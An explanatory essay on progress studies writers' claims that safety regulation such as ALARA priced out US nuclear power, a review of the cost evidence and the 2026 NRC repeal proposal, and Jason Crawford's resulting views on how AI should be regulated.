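# Progress studies writers on why nuclear power failed and what AI should learn

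## Crawford's review of Devanney: how safety rules priced out nuclear power

Progress studies is a loose movement of writers and researchers who study why technological and economic progress happens and how to get more of it. Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, is one of its central figures. He and several others in the movement believe that safety regulation, more than the technology itself, made nuclear power expensive in the United States, and they cite that history in the debate over how governments should regulate AI.

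These writers are interested in stalled technologies because they can compare them with successful ones. Crawford (2021) opened his review of Devanney's book on nuclear power with this point, and he knew of few technologies that had promised more and fallen further short. In the 1950s, people expected nuclear power to be the energy source of the future. Two generations later, it supplied about a tenth of the world's electricity, and even the "advanced" reactor designs used concepts first tested in the 1960s.

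Jack Devanney argues in *Why Nuclear Power has been a Flop* (2020), the book Crawford reviews, that fission is inherently cheap and that regulation made it expensive. Devanney came to the subject late. He trained as a naval architect, worked for the US Navy and its shipyards for about ten years, and then went into oil tankers, where he managed the building of eight supertankers in Korea. His company, ThorCon, is trying to build a molten-salt reactor in Indonesia, so he has a financial interest in the answer. Most of Crawford's post restates Devanney's case, and Crawford gives his own opinion only at the end.

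### A cost curve that turned around

Through the 1950s and 1960s, American reactors got cheaper as utilities built more of them. Many industries follow this kind of learning curve, with each doubling of total output cutting the cost per unit by a roughly constant share, typically 10 to 25 percent. Devanney cites an estimate of about 25 percent for US nuclear plants. Around 1970, costs began to rise instead. By the mid-1970s the best new American plants cost about $3,000 per kilowatt of capacity, four times the late-1960s level, and the worst were heading for $10,000. These are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if the plant were built in a single night.

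The price of nuclear electricity depends mainly on the cost of construction. By Devanney's figures, a plant that costs $2,500 per kilowatt to build can sell power at 3.5 to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), against about 5 cents for coal. South Korea was still building at roughly that price in the 2010s. Devanney writes in *Nuclear is Too Costly* that the recent Vogtle 3 and 4 reactors in the United States will cost more than $10,000 per kilowatt.

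Devanney also maintains that nuclear power once cost less than 3 cents per kWh in today's money and could do so again. This figure has weaker support, because it goes back to 1965, when General Electric had to show the Tennessee Valley Authority, a big public utility, that a reactor would cost less than 0.37 cents per kWh. That was a seller's forecast, and Devanney reports that vendors were pricing aggressively to win market share. His better evidence is the cost data of Charles Komanoff, a critic of the industry, who put nuclear and coal plants at about the same construction cost in 1971. Nuclear fuel was cheaper, which gave nuclear the overall cost advantage.

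### From a dose model to a treadmill

Devanney's explanation of the reversal starts with cancer. Very high doses of radiation burn and kill, and nobody disputes that. At low doses the worry is extra cancer years later, and American agencies estimate it with the linear no-threshold model, or LNT. Under LNT, risk rises in proportion to dose, doses add up over time however slowly they arrive, and no dose is free of risk. One millisievert each to 5,000 people then does as much harm as 5,000 millisieverts to one person. (Nature gives most people between one and a few millisieverts a year.)

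Devanney spends the longest chapter of his book attacking this model. He points out that cells repair broken DNA within hours, so a dose spread over years should do less damage than the same dose in a minute. He works through studies of atom bomb survivors, nuclear shipyard workers, regions with high natural radiation such as Kerala in India, and patients whom doctors injected with plutonium without their consent. One of those patients, Albert Stevens, lived for more than twenty years afterward and absorbed 64 sieverts, a tenth of which would have killed him if absorbed all at once. This is a single case, and it is better evidence on whether the rate of exposure matters than on how many cancers a small dose causes. Devanney concludes from all these studies that low doses do no detectable harm. Crawford warns that this is Devanney's interpretation and that the researchers did not always draw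 the same conclusion from their data.

If regulators assume that no dose of radiation is safe, they have to set the limit by something other than harm. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, proposed that plants hold exposures "as low as practicable." The wording became "as low as reasonably achievable," or ALARA, in the final rule of 1975, which requires operators to cut exposure below the legal limit as far as is reasonable. According to Devanney, in *ALARA*, regulators in practice ask "can you afford the reduction?" rather than whether the benefit of a further cut outweighs its cost. They treat a new requirement as achievable if a plant can meet it and still compete with coal. The phrase doesn't mention the price of coal. That link is Devanney's account of how regulators behave, and the rest of his argument depends on it.

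Suppose coal power costs 5 cents per kWh and nuclear power could cost 3. In an ordinary market, the 2-cent gap would go to customers as lower bills or to builders as profit, which would attract more builders. According to Devanney, the regulator instead sees 2 cents that could be spent on safety, and adds requirements until nuclear power also costs 5 cents. If an engineer then finds a way to save 1 cent, the cost drops to 4 cents, and the regulator adds requirements until it returns to 5. The last two rows of the table add a temporary rise in the price of coal power to 8 cents, a figure chosen only for illustration.

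| Step (cents per kWh) | Coal | Nuclear before added rules | Cost of added rules | Nuclear in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Rules fill the gap | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A new design saves 1 cent | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rules fill the new gap | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Coal becomes scarce | 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Coal recovers, the rules stay | 5 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

By the fourth row, the technology has improved by a third, but the customer still pays 5 cents. Whoever finances the new design takes all the risk and gains nothing over the old one. Devanney observes in *There are only tradeoffs, part 2* that investors therefore stick with the old design. This is why he doesn't expect cheaper reactors to rescue nuclear power while ALARA remains in force.

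His most memorable example of what officials can find reasonable comes from the nuclear engineer Ted Rockwell. At a government laboratory in Idaho, a forklift dripped slightly radioactive pool water along a road. The laboratory dug a trench two feet wide and half a mile long to remove the contaminated blacktop, hauled it away for burial, and hired a firm to repave. The new paving material contained local slag, which is naturally high in thorium, and the new road was more radioactive than the blacktop it replaced. The story illustrates the officials' attitude, but because it happened at a laboratory, it doesn't show what ALARA added to the price of a power plant.

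### Why costs did not come back down

The last row of the table is the regulatory ratchet, the tendency of safety rules to tighten after accidents, lawsuits or price rises and almost never loosen. Devanney ties it to the oil shocks. By early 1974 oil cost $11 a barrel, five times its 1968 price, and by 1977 coal cost two and a half times its 1970 price. Utilities rushed to order coal and nuclear plants, and because power was so valuable, they cared more about speed than cost.

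The AEC had just begun to issue Regulatory Guides, with four in 1970, 21 in 1971 and 33 in 1972. The guides were officially advisory, but applicants complied because negotiating an alternative took time, and once one applicant had agreed to a guide, the staff expected the same of the next. Between 1973 and 1978, the concrete in a typical plant rose from 90,000 to 162,000 cubic yards and the electrical cable from 670,000 to 1,267,000 yards. Devanney finds the increase in cable especially absurd, since digital electronics should have reduced the amount needed. One cause was a ban on multiplexing, which sends many signals down a single wire. Labor rose from 4.8 hours per kilowatt in 1967 to 28.5 in 1980.

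Coal also went through a boom, with strikes, higher wages and the reopening of poor mines. When demand slackened, those mines closed, and by 2000 coal was as cheap in real terms as in 1970. Nuclear plants' extra costs remained because they came from rules that nobody repealed.

Some of those rules also applied to plants that were already half built. Applying new safety requirements to plants in operation or under construction is called backfitting, and the standard example is Sequoyah in Tennessee. Construction began in 1968, with completion due in 1973 at a cost of $300 million. The plant opened in 1981, eight years late, and cost $1,700 million. By 1974, Congress's auditors had already counted 23 changes that required builders to tear out and rebuild something or add a new part. Devanney calls Sequoyah's experience typical. The dollar figures appear not to be adjusted for inflation. If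 so, inflation explains a good part of the rise, since American consumer prices went up about two and a half times between 1968 and 1981. The auditors' count also doesn't show how much each change cost.

The treadmill also has a limit. When nuclear power costs 8 cents and coal 5, as in the table, a regulator has no gap left to fill, so new requirements would not absorb a 1-cent saving by an engineer. A test of affordability can push nuclear power up to its rival's price but not far beyond, and American plants cost far more than that. Devanney grants that fuel prices can't explain the most expensive plants, and he blames the utilities for those. Most utilities were regulated monopolies that could pass their costs on to customers and earn a return on the money spent, so they had little reason to resist a backfit and some reason to welcome it. This second mechanism needs ALARA to start but not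 to continue.

Crawford, following Devanney, also faults the regulator's incentives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed American reactors since 1975. Crawford stresses that its staff mostly favor nuclear power, which is why they went to work there, but they get no credit for a plant that runs well and take the blame for one that fails. They aren't penalized for delays, which even bring in money, because applicants pay close to $300 an hour for review and the whole process can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That income stops when the agency approves a design. Devanney concedes in a footnote that operating plants pay an annual fee, but he says it is far smaller and goes to a different part of the bureaucracy. When he once asked a group of Indonesian regulators to weigh nuclear power against coal, one of them stood up and answered, "I don't care what the problems with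 coal are. I'm a nuclear regulator."

### The promise that accidents would not happen

Devanney criticizes the nuclear industry almost as harshly as he criticizes its regulators. He accuses both of telling the public that a serious release of radiation was too unlikely to think about, at around one in a million per reactor per year. They had to try to make that claim true, and they could spend unlimited money trying. Each accident then destroyed trust that a more honest forecast might have preserved. Crawford repeats the book's comparison with airlines, which put a flight recorder on every plane because they expect some to crash.

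Accidents have been far more frequent than the promised one per million reactor-years, but Devanney's replacement figure of one per 3,000 depends on what is counted. Crawford's summary lists three disasters, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in just under 15,000 reactor-years, or about one per 5,000. The book counts damaged reactor cores instead: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl, three at Fukushima and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Six in 15,000 is one per 2,500, which Devanney rounds to 3,000. Counting cores is a fair way to measure how often a core melts, but it overstates how often the public will face a disaster, since a single tsunami wrecked all three cores at Fukushima. With roughly 440 reactors in the world, one per 5,000 means an accident about every eleven years, and one per 3,000 means one about every seven. Either rate is at least 200 times the promised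 one. A 1974 government study was less optimistic than that promise and expected core damage once in 17,000 reactor-years. That is still about seven times rarer than the book's count of damaged cores implies.

Estimates of the harm from such accidents also depend on the dose model. Devanney estimates that Chernobyl killed about 50 people and shortened perhaps 1,500 lives. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, used LNT to estimate 26,000 deaths. Devanney expects no detectable harm from Fukushima's radiation and blames the evacuation, which killed at least 1,600 people, most of them old and ill.

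### What Devanney would do instead

Devanney's first reform is to replace LNT with an S-shaped curve. Every dose would still carry some risk, but at low doses the risk would be orders of magnitude smaller than LNT implies. He would also replace ALARA with firm limits. The regulator would set a maximum dose rate, enforce it, and require no reductions below it. He suggests treating anything under 4 millisieverts a month as no health concern. That is about 50 millisieverts a year, the current limit for nuclear workers and fifty times the current limit for the public. By his own model, a lifetime at that rate would shorten a person's life by about three days. He also wants lawmakers to set the limits, considering the harm from coal and gas when they do.

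Devanney would give test reactors separate rules. He complains that a company now cannot license a design until it has answered every safety question, but cannot build a reactor to answer those questions without a license. He proposes a federal "Protopark" on empty land, where developers would rent space and test prototypes at their own expense. Each developer would need a bond from an insurer, whose inspector could stop the tests by withdrawing the bond. He would also let plant workers report their own mistakes confidentially, as American pilots do, and a voluntary report would count in their favor.

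Several proposals aim to change the regulator's incentives. A tax on each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity would replace hourly fees as the agency's funding, so its income would grow with the industry. Applicants who thought a refusal was unlawful could take it to three arbitrators. If they lost, they would pay a substantial fine, and if they won, the officials responsible would lose their jobs.

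Devanney would also rely heavily on liability, the duty to pay for harm after it happens. Every plant would have to carry insurance for a reasonable worst case, and victims would receive fixed payments based on their dose. Underwriters would inspect plants closely because their own money would be at stake. This scheme depends on the first reform, since Devanney says that no one can insure against a sizable release if LNT is valid.

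In a later essay, Devanney goes further and proposes moving nuclear power from "proactive" regulation, in which an agency tries to prevent harm, to "reactive" regulation, in which whoever causes harm pays for it. He would hand the NRC's work to the Environmental Protection Agency and let the NRC disappear. In *New edition of Why Nuclear Power has been a Flop*, he describes an expanded book of nearly 400 pages with a rewritten chapter on certification by underwriters, and admits that the original message has become buried.

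### Crawford's verdict

Crawford found Devanney's arguments "compelling" but said he was too early in his research to evaluate them fully. He liked that Devanney put numbers on his claims, cited sources, blamed systems rather than villains, and offered practical alternatives. He also asked for thoughtful counterarguments.

Crawford named three large gaps in the book. He wanted an explicit economic model showing how the price of nuclear electricity divides among construction, operation and fuel, and how sensitive it is to interest rates and building time. Without one, a reader cannot tell how much of Sequoyah's cost came from the rules and how much from eight extra years of borrowing. He also noted that the book left out the spread of nuclear weapons and the role of the utilities, some of which he believed had profit margins guaranteed by law. An edition from later in 2021 discusses the utilities,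 but only in a few sentences and a footnote.

Crawford also posted the review on the forum LessWrong, as *Why has nuclear power been a flop?*, and readers there raised further objections. One asked whether a tax per kilowatt-hour would reward the agency for approving everything at once; another answered that a safety scandal would still ruin careers. A third blamed high costs on the habit of redesigning each plant for its site. The most serious objection came from a reader who estimated that the Fukushima accident cost $187 billion. He argued that one such accident can wipe out the lifetime profits of many reactors, so builders have good reason not to cut costs as other industries do. Devanney's supporters can reply that much of that money paid for evacuation and cleanup that would be needless under his dose model, so this dispute is also about LNT.

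Others reached a conclusion more quickly. Four days after the review appeared, and without having read the book, the economist John Cochrane (2021) wrote in *Nuclear power and growth*, "Regulation killed this industry." He took the review as evidence on whether the long slowdown in economic growth comes from a shortage of ideas or from bad politics.

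## Does the evidence on nuclear costs support the ALARA story?

Cochrane's sentence makes a broader claim than Devanney's theory. Regulation could have raised the cost of American nuclear plants without ALARA being the main cause. And even if ALARA did raise costs in the 1970s, repealing it now might save little. There is good evidence that regulation raised costs but much weaker evidence that ALARA caused most of the increase, and the few numbers available on repeal suggest small savings.

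### The rule before 1975

The words "as low as reasonably achievable" entered federal rules only in 1975 and 1976, after American construction costs began rising around 1970. This timing is weaker evidence against Devanney than it seems, because the idea is older than the phrase. The Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety, quotes a 1954 government handbook that recommended keeping exposure "at the lowest possible level in all cases." By 1957 the scientific council behind the handbook was asking for doses "as low as practical."

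On 3 December 1970 the AEC turned this advice into a requirement for power reactors. Designers and operators had to keep the radioactivity in effluents, the gases and liquids that a plant releases in normal operation, "as low as practicable." The requirement included no numbers. The AEC proposed some in June 1971 and held 25 days of hearings, and its successor, the NRC, announced the final ones in 1975 in its *Opinion of the Commission*. The switch from "practicable" to "reasonably achievable" followed the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which had said the new wording did not change the objective.

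An earlier version of ALARA was in the rules by the end of 1970, so it did not come too late to contribute to the rise in costs. But that does not show that it started the rise. The 1970 rule covered only effluents, and utilities had designed the plants then under construction before it existed. The same principle had also been official advice through the 1950s and 1960s, while costs were falling.

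### Which rules were ALARA rules

Crawford's review lists the requirements that Devanney considers most wasteful. In 1972 regulators began to treat the instant disappearance of a section of the main cooling pipe as a credible accident. Designers had to add restraints to keep a broken pipe from whipping around, larger emergency cooling systems, and diesel generators that start within moments. Devanney objects that steel does not fail that way and that a pipe will leak visibly before it breaks. The list also includes quality control that checks paperwork instead of the work itself, where Devanney would rather "test the weld, not the welder," and a ban on multiplexing (sending several signals over one cable), which meant plants needed much more cable.

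None of these is an ALARA rule in the legal sense. The general ALARA requirement, in Part 20 of the federal nuclear regulations, covers doses from "normal licensee activities," as the NRC puts it in a 2022 manual on the value of avoiding radiation. The pipe-break rule concerns an accident, the multiplexing ban concerned the wiring of sensors and controls, and quality control concerns whether builders followed the design. Backfits fall under a separate rule, which normally requires the NRC to show a substantial safety gain that justifies the cost.

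Devanney uses "ALARA" more loosely, for a habit of demanding more safety as long as the plant can pay for it. His defenders can add that fear of small doses drives the accident rules too, because regulators who thought a minor release harmless would demand less equipment to prevent one. This is probably partly right, but emergency cooling also guards against a melted core and a large release, which nobody thinks harmless. And if the problem is an attitude to risk, deleting the ALARA phrase from Part 20 won't remove the requirements for pipe restraints and diesel generators.

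Complying with the narrower, legal ALARA means paying for things like filters, waste treatment and staff who plan work to limit exposure. In *Is ALARA reform needed?*, Loewen (2011) estimated that there were three or four such staff per plant, or about 350 across the country's 104 reactors. He was the incoming president of the American Nuclear Society and a critic of ALARA, so he had no motive to understate the burden. At $200,000 a year each, these staff would cost less than $700,000 per reactor, or under a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour at a large one. This leaves out equipment and slower maintenance, but those would have to cost hundreds of times as much as the staff to account for the 2-cent gap in the example of Devanney's treadmill.

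### What counts as reasonable

Part 20 defines ALARA as "making every reasonable effort" to keep exposure as far below the dose limits as is practical. Operators must take into account the state of technology, the cost of an improvement relative to its public health benefit, other social considerations, and the public interest in using nuclear energy. The definition does not mention what a plant can afford. As written, ALARA requires operators to compare costs and benefits, the comparison Devanney accuses regulators of leaving out.

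The 1975 decision on effluents fits his account in one respect. Every plant had to meet design targets for the yearly dose to any person outside it, 3 millirem from liquids and 5 from gases, whatever the equipment cost. A millirem is a hundredth of a millisievert, so these targets are a few percent of the natural background dose. But below those targets, the NRC would require further equipment "when, and only when" its yearly cost was less than the value of the dose it averted. The agency also tripled the skin dose that the AEC had proposed to allow, from 5 millirem to 15, after evidence that builders could not practicably meet the lower figure. This suggests that the agency was not trying to absorb all the money plants could spare.

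To weigh dollars against radiation, the NRC needs a price for a person-rem. This unit adds up the doses of everyone in a population, measured in rem (1 rem is 10 millisieverts). In 1975 the agency chose $1,000, slightly above the highest published estimate; the lowest was $10. It moved to $2,000 in 1995 and to $5,200 in 2022. The NRC (2022) reached the latest figure by multiplying two numbers:

- $9.0 million, the amount society would pay to prevent one death, inferred from what people pay for small reductions in risk
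- 0.00058, the chance of a fatal cancer per person-rem under LNT

The product is $5,220 in 2014 dollars, which the agency rounds. The staff also test their results at $2,600 and $7,800. The effluent rule still uses its 1975 figure of $1,000, so inflation has made that part of ALARA less demanding over time.

*The bad science behind expensive nuclear*, a progress studies article in Works in Progress, describes an upgrade that fails the test. GE Hitachi wanted to build a reactor in Wales, and British regulators demanded filters on every ventilation duct in the reactor and turbine buildings, as well as a new duct layout. According to the company, the changes would cut exposure in routine operation by 0.0001 millisieverts a year, about what a person gets from eating a banana.

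Suppose, very generously, that a million people each avoided that dose. The total would be 10 person-rem a year, worth $52,000 at the NRC's price, or $3.1 million over 60 years before discounting. At $20 million to install, a filter system would cost more than six times that. If only 10,000 people avoided the dose, the benefit would be $520 a year. The British regulators also wanted the filters for accidents, and this calculation leaves out that benefit.

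American practice has limited spending on dose reduction less strictly than the American rule does. The NRC conceded in July 2026 that people had often applied its standards "without a reasonable stopping point," and that plants' own benchmarks for spending to avoid dose were generally well above the official value. This supports Devanney's complaint about excess. It supports his mechanism less strongly, because the agency's 2022 manual attributes the high benchmarks to shortages of qualified workers, which give plants their own reasons to limit exposure, whatever the price of coal. The concession also came after a presidential order to reconsider ALARA. As recently as 2021, the agency had rejected petitions to drop the principle, replying that ALARA requires reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose.

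### What the cost studies can separate

The most widely cited figures on construction costs come from a 2016 paper by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, who collected the costs of reactors around the world. Nordhaus returned to the figures in *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, written for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors nuclear power. The three authors compared American reactors completed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 with those under construction at the time and finished later. The later group's median cost was 2.8 times as high, and its median building time was 2.2 times as long. Slower projects cost more even with interest excluded, which led them to suspect that licensing, regulatory delay and backfits had raised costs.

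The comparison probably overstates the effect of the accident. Slow, badly run projects were more likely than quick ones to be unfinished in 1979, so the later group would have looked worse even under unchanged rules. Still, the NRC stopped licensing after the accident and then issued hundreds of new requirements, covering everything from fire protection to backup cooling. Many of these applied to half-built plants and very likely added substantially to their cost.

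An earlier jump in costs followed a 1971 court decision about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The court held that the AEC had to apply the new National Environmental Policy Act to reactor licensing. Licensing stopped for about two years while the agency rewrote its standards. The Breakthrough Institute calculates that reactors completed under the new standards took over two years longer to build and cost about 25 percent more. That is much less than the fourfold rise Devanney reports between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. The two comparisons group plants differently, but the gap is large enough that other causes could explain much of the rise. The institute cites wages, materials, and new rules on emergency cooling and on warm water released into rivers.

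The Breakthrough Institute therefore argues that regulation tightened in two sudden steps rather than through a gradual ratchet. ALARA triggered neither step. The first followed a ruling on environmental law, and the second followed an accident. The institute agrees with Devanney that regulators were trying to reduce low-dose risks too small to observe. It also argues that regulation adds more cost through the resulting designs than through paperwork.

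Other writers explain the rising costs differently. Rogé Karma, in *The Atlantic*, noted that costs were already rising before Three Mile Island and blamed the American habit of building many different designs. He quoted Lovering among the experts who support standard designs, so she and Nordhaus, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, now stress different remedies. David Fickling of Bloomberg emphasized the electricity market, because no country has built many reactors without monopoly utilities. Nordhaus accepts that both factors mattered but thinks standardization explains less than its advocates claim. In France, costs rose with each new class of standardized reactor, and South Korea built nine imported reactors of three different designs at costs comparable to much of its later standard fleet.

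Devanney's own figures also suggest that extra requirements were only part of the reason costs rose. Labor per kilowatt rose sixfold between 1967 and 1980, while the cable in a typical plant did not quite double between 1973 and 1978. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but extra material is unlikely to explain that much extra labor. Crews were probably also getting less done per hour. Tearing out finished work after a rule change would have that effect, as would poor management.

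Costs in other countries are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the ALARA theory. ALARA is an international principle, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the main treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants, incorporates it. South Korea belongs to that treaty and kept building cheaply into the 2010s. The US Navy also trains its reactor crews in ALARA; Loewen first encountered it on his third day at a Navy prototype. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, argues that rising costs in the United States were "never inevitable" and reflected policy choices, because several other countries avoided them. If so, ALARA by itself cannot be the choice that set the United States apart, because countries that built more cheaply follow it too. Works in Progress partly answers this objection by arguing that American, British and German regulators interpret the principle unusually broadly,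 which would put the blame on the institutions that apply the rule rather than on the rule itself.

### The dispute over low doses

Critics of ALARA usually attack LNT as well, since a duty to keep reducing exposure makes little sense if small doses are harmless. Works in Progress compares LNT to the belief that a hundred glasses of wine in one day do the same harm as one glass a day for a hundred days. One reader replied that wine does not directly mutate DNA. The magazine also says that natural radiation in Iowa and the Dakotas exceeds 7 millisieverts a year, compared with 2 or 3 for most people in Britain and the United States.

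The better defense of LNT rests on data. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), two large continuing studies, the International Nuclear Workers Study and the Million Person Study, have so far found that the risk of some cancers rises in a straight line with total dose, even at low doses. Both follow people who were exposed over years of work, so they bear directly on Devanney's argument that slow exposure does little harm. The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that a safe threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 10 millisieverts. At the exposure rate Devanney would treat as no health concern, a person would reach that dose in under three months. His own S-shaped curve has no threshold either, so his disagreement with his opponents is about how fast the risk shrinks as doses get smaller.

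Researchers have trouble settling this because ordinary cancer is so common. If 10,000 people each received 1 rem, about six of them would die of cancer as a result, at the risk figure behind the $5,200. About 2,000 would die of solid cancers anyway, and chance alone could easily move that number by 40 in either direction, so a study of that size could not distinguish LNT from no effect.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* presents LNT as the established science on which ALARA rests, and as a reason to keep ALARA. That conclusion does not quite follow, because the price of $5,200 per person-rem already assumes that LNT is true, and the Welsh filters still fail the cost-benefit test. Someone can accept LNT and still refuse to spend $20 million on $3 million of benefit. If the real risk were a tenth as large,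 the price would drop to about $520 and many more upgrades would fail.

### The first attempt at repeal

American regulators are now carrying out part of Devanney's program. On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to reconsider LNT and ALARA and to consider fixed radiation limits in their place. The order's goal is to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The Energy Department dropped ALARA from its own radiation rules in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

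The NRC released its proposal on 1 July 2026. It would remove ALARA from the regulations but keep the linear model, because the agency found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready for use. The agency also declined to rely on fixed limits alone, since no one has established a dose below which radiation causes no cancer. The basic limits would stay at 5 rem a year for workers and 100 millirem a year for the public. Below those limits, the agency would require more precautions as doses rise. Its examples include training at 100 millirem a year and a personal dose monitor at 500.

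Some provisions loosen the rules outright. Workers could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their five-year average stayed below it. The threshold for effluents would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year, which the NRC estimates would raise the risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04 to 0.09 percent. Operators could also compare costs and benefits before adding protection, and the draft guidance uses $5,200 per person-rem as its example, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Allowing this comparison would make explicit the test that ALARA always implied.

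In late July, the agency expected to finish the rule within months (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, Associated Press). The rule was still a proposal on 27 August (Brumfiel 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, NPR). Public comment closed on 31 August, and the agency has to answer significant comments when it issues a final version.

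The NRC expects the whole package to save the industry about $9.53 million a year, or roughly a thousandth of a cent per kilowatt-hour if spread over the output of 100 gigawatts of reactors. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that the savings were "quite small" and could vanish if workers asked for higher pay in return for higher doses.

The estimate's limits partly favor Devanney. The NRC did not quantify every benefit, and a forecast of annual savings is a poor measure of what decades of caution have added to reactor designs. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects no major changes at existing plants but thinks clearer rules will help companies designing small new reactors. No construction cost yet reflects the new approach, because nobody could have designed, licensed and built a power plant under it in the months since the Energy Department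 acted.

Even if costs later fall, it would be hard to credit the ALARA rule, because the NRC proposed a second rule on the same day and the two may take effect together. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) describes the second rule, which would change reactor licensing, safety oversight and the choice of sites. These changes are closer to the delays and design demands that the cost studies point to.

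## What Crawford concludes for AI safety rules

Crawford's argument about AI does not depend on ALARA being the main reason reactors became expensive. In *Who regulates the regulators?* (The Roots of Progress, May 2023), he conceded that ALARA "isn't the singular root cause" of nuclear power's problems, because other countries and the US Navy follow the same principle, as the construction writer Brian Potter had pointed out. He still accepted Devanney's account of regulators' incentives, and he found the same incentives in other agencies.

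### The same pattern in medicine

Crawford criticizes review-and-approval regulation, under which nobody may build or sell something until an agency has approved it. He thinks such systems tend to go wrong in the same way. After a disaster, the government creates an approval process, which helps at first. When a second disaster happens anyway, people conclude that the reviewers were too lenient, so the rules get stricter. Nobody loosens them later because that would look like not caring about safety.

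One of Crawford's examples is the institutional review board, a panel that must approve the ethics of a medical study before it starts. The United States set up these boards around 1974, after researchers had injected patients with cancer cells and given hepatitis to mentally disabled children. Crawford relies here on a book by the physician Simon Whitney, as reviewed by the blogger Scott Alexander. By Whitney's account, the boards worked well for almost 25 years. Then a patient died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, and a federal official under pressure from Congress shut down every study there and at a dozen or so other research centers, often over trivial infractions. The institutions that survived hired administrators whose job was to avoid any possible fault. One board later wanted patients to read and sign a four-page consent form while having a heart attack. Alexander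 estimates very roughly that the boards save a handful of lives a year and cause between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths, mostly through delay.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went through the cycle more slowly. The 1906 law behind it let officials punish false labels but gave them no power over new drugs before sale. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibiotic in a toxic relative of antifreeze and sold it untested. More than 100 people died, and the toll might have passed 4,000 if field agents had not tracked down about 95 percent of the supply. Congress then required companies to show that a drug was safe, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object before approval became automatic. The next disaster was thalidomide, a tranquilizer that caused birth defects in some 10,000 infants in Europe. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, lengthened the review period to 180 days and required companies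 to prove that drugs work, not only that they are safe. The requirement to prove that drugs work came from a senator's earlier investigation of drug prices, and he used the thalidomide scandal to get it passed.

Crawford's explanation is the one-sided incentives he described at the NRC, where officials take the blame for failures but not for delays. In the early 1980s, an FDA team was ready to approve genetically engineered insulin after four months, although the average review took more than two and a half years. The supervisor agreed that the evidence was good but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." Lawsuits have tightened environmental review requirements even without a disaster.

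Crawford concludes that the whole model "is broken," but his own cases better support a narrower claim, that approval systems decay and nobody repairs them. The ethics boards worked well for a quarter-century. The years after the 1938 drug law were the golden age of antibiotics, when American death rates fell faster than at any other time in the century. Thalidomide was arguably the approval system's greatest success, because the FDA, still working under the 1938 law, kept the drug off the American market. Someone who accepted the narrower claim might give an AI agency a strict deadline or an expiry date rather than oppose it altogether. Crawford also picked failures to make his point, as he partly admits. He lists building codes, restaurant inspections and driver's licenses as rules that seem to have made people safer without crippling anything, and says he would like to know why.

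### Taking the risk seriously

Also in 2023, Crawford applied the argument to AI in an essay for readers who like technology and tend to dismiss talk of AI doom. Microsoft had called for a new government agency and OpenAI for an international authority. Crawford feared an agency that would demand proof of safety before approving any AI system, and warned that AI could end up "like nuclear," with progress stalled for decades. He preferred the Department of Transportation's approach to self-driving cars, which let companies keep developing the technology and put it on the road in cautious steps.

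Crawford spends most of the essay, though, arguing that those readers are wrong to treat safety as the enemy. Early cars had no seat belts, and many early X-ray technicians lost hands to radiation. Engineers fixed such problems by learning from accidents, which worked, but only after people had died. As life became safer, people began to expect new technologies to start out safe, which Crawford calls rational. He adds that AI could be dangerous even without goals of its own, because an ordinary bug in software that runs planes, power plants and financial markets could cause a disaster.

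He calls this attitude solutionism, which means admitting a technology's risks, looking for them eagerly, and solving them without halting the technology. It is also a tactic, because worried people will adopt somebody's program, and if technologists offer only reassurance, that program will come from people who want to stop the technology.

Readers pressed Crawford on how hard AI safety is, which solutionism leaves open. One reader contrasted an optimistic view, in which almost any honest attempt at safety works, with a pessimistic one, in which the first ten ideas fail for subtle reasons and a single mistake could kill everyone. A pessimist could accept everything Crawford says about solving problems and still want to halt AI while researchers look for the solution. So the disagreement over a pause is mostly about whether people will get another chance if an attempt at safety fails.

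### What he would and would not allow

Crawford became specific in June 2024, in an exchange of letters with Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine. Collier and Crawford, in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, set the progress movement beside effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members worry about AI. Crawford favors:

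- thorough testing of AI models before release
- monitoring of models in use
- plans along the lines of responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to stronger precautions as its models become more dangerous
- better defenses against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI causes them

Crawford opposes new government agencies to regulate AI, especially any whose approval would be required before a system's release or that see their job as making sure systems are "proven safe." He also opposes licensing advanced chips, clusters of them, or training runs (the long computations that produce a model), and he finds the surveillance needed to enforce such licenses frightening.

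The scaling policies are in slight tension with his earlier essay, because they are a form of internal review and approval. That essay gave Google as an example of overgrown review, citing a former employee who said that a minor change to a minor product needed more than 15 approvals. Crawford answers that a company that becomes too cautious loses business to its competitors, while no rival can replace the NRC. But a careful company also loses business when its rivals are less careful, and the danger from AI would fall largely on people who are not the company's customers.

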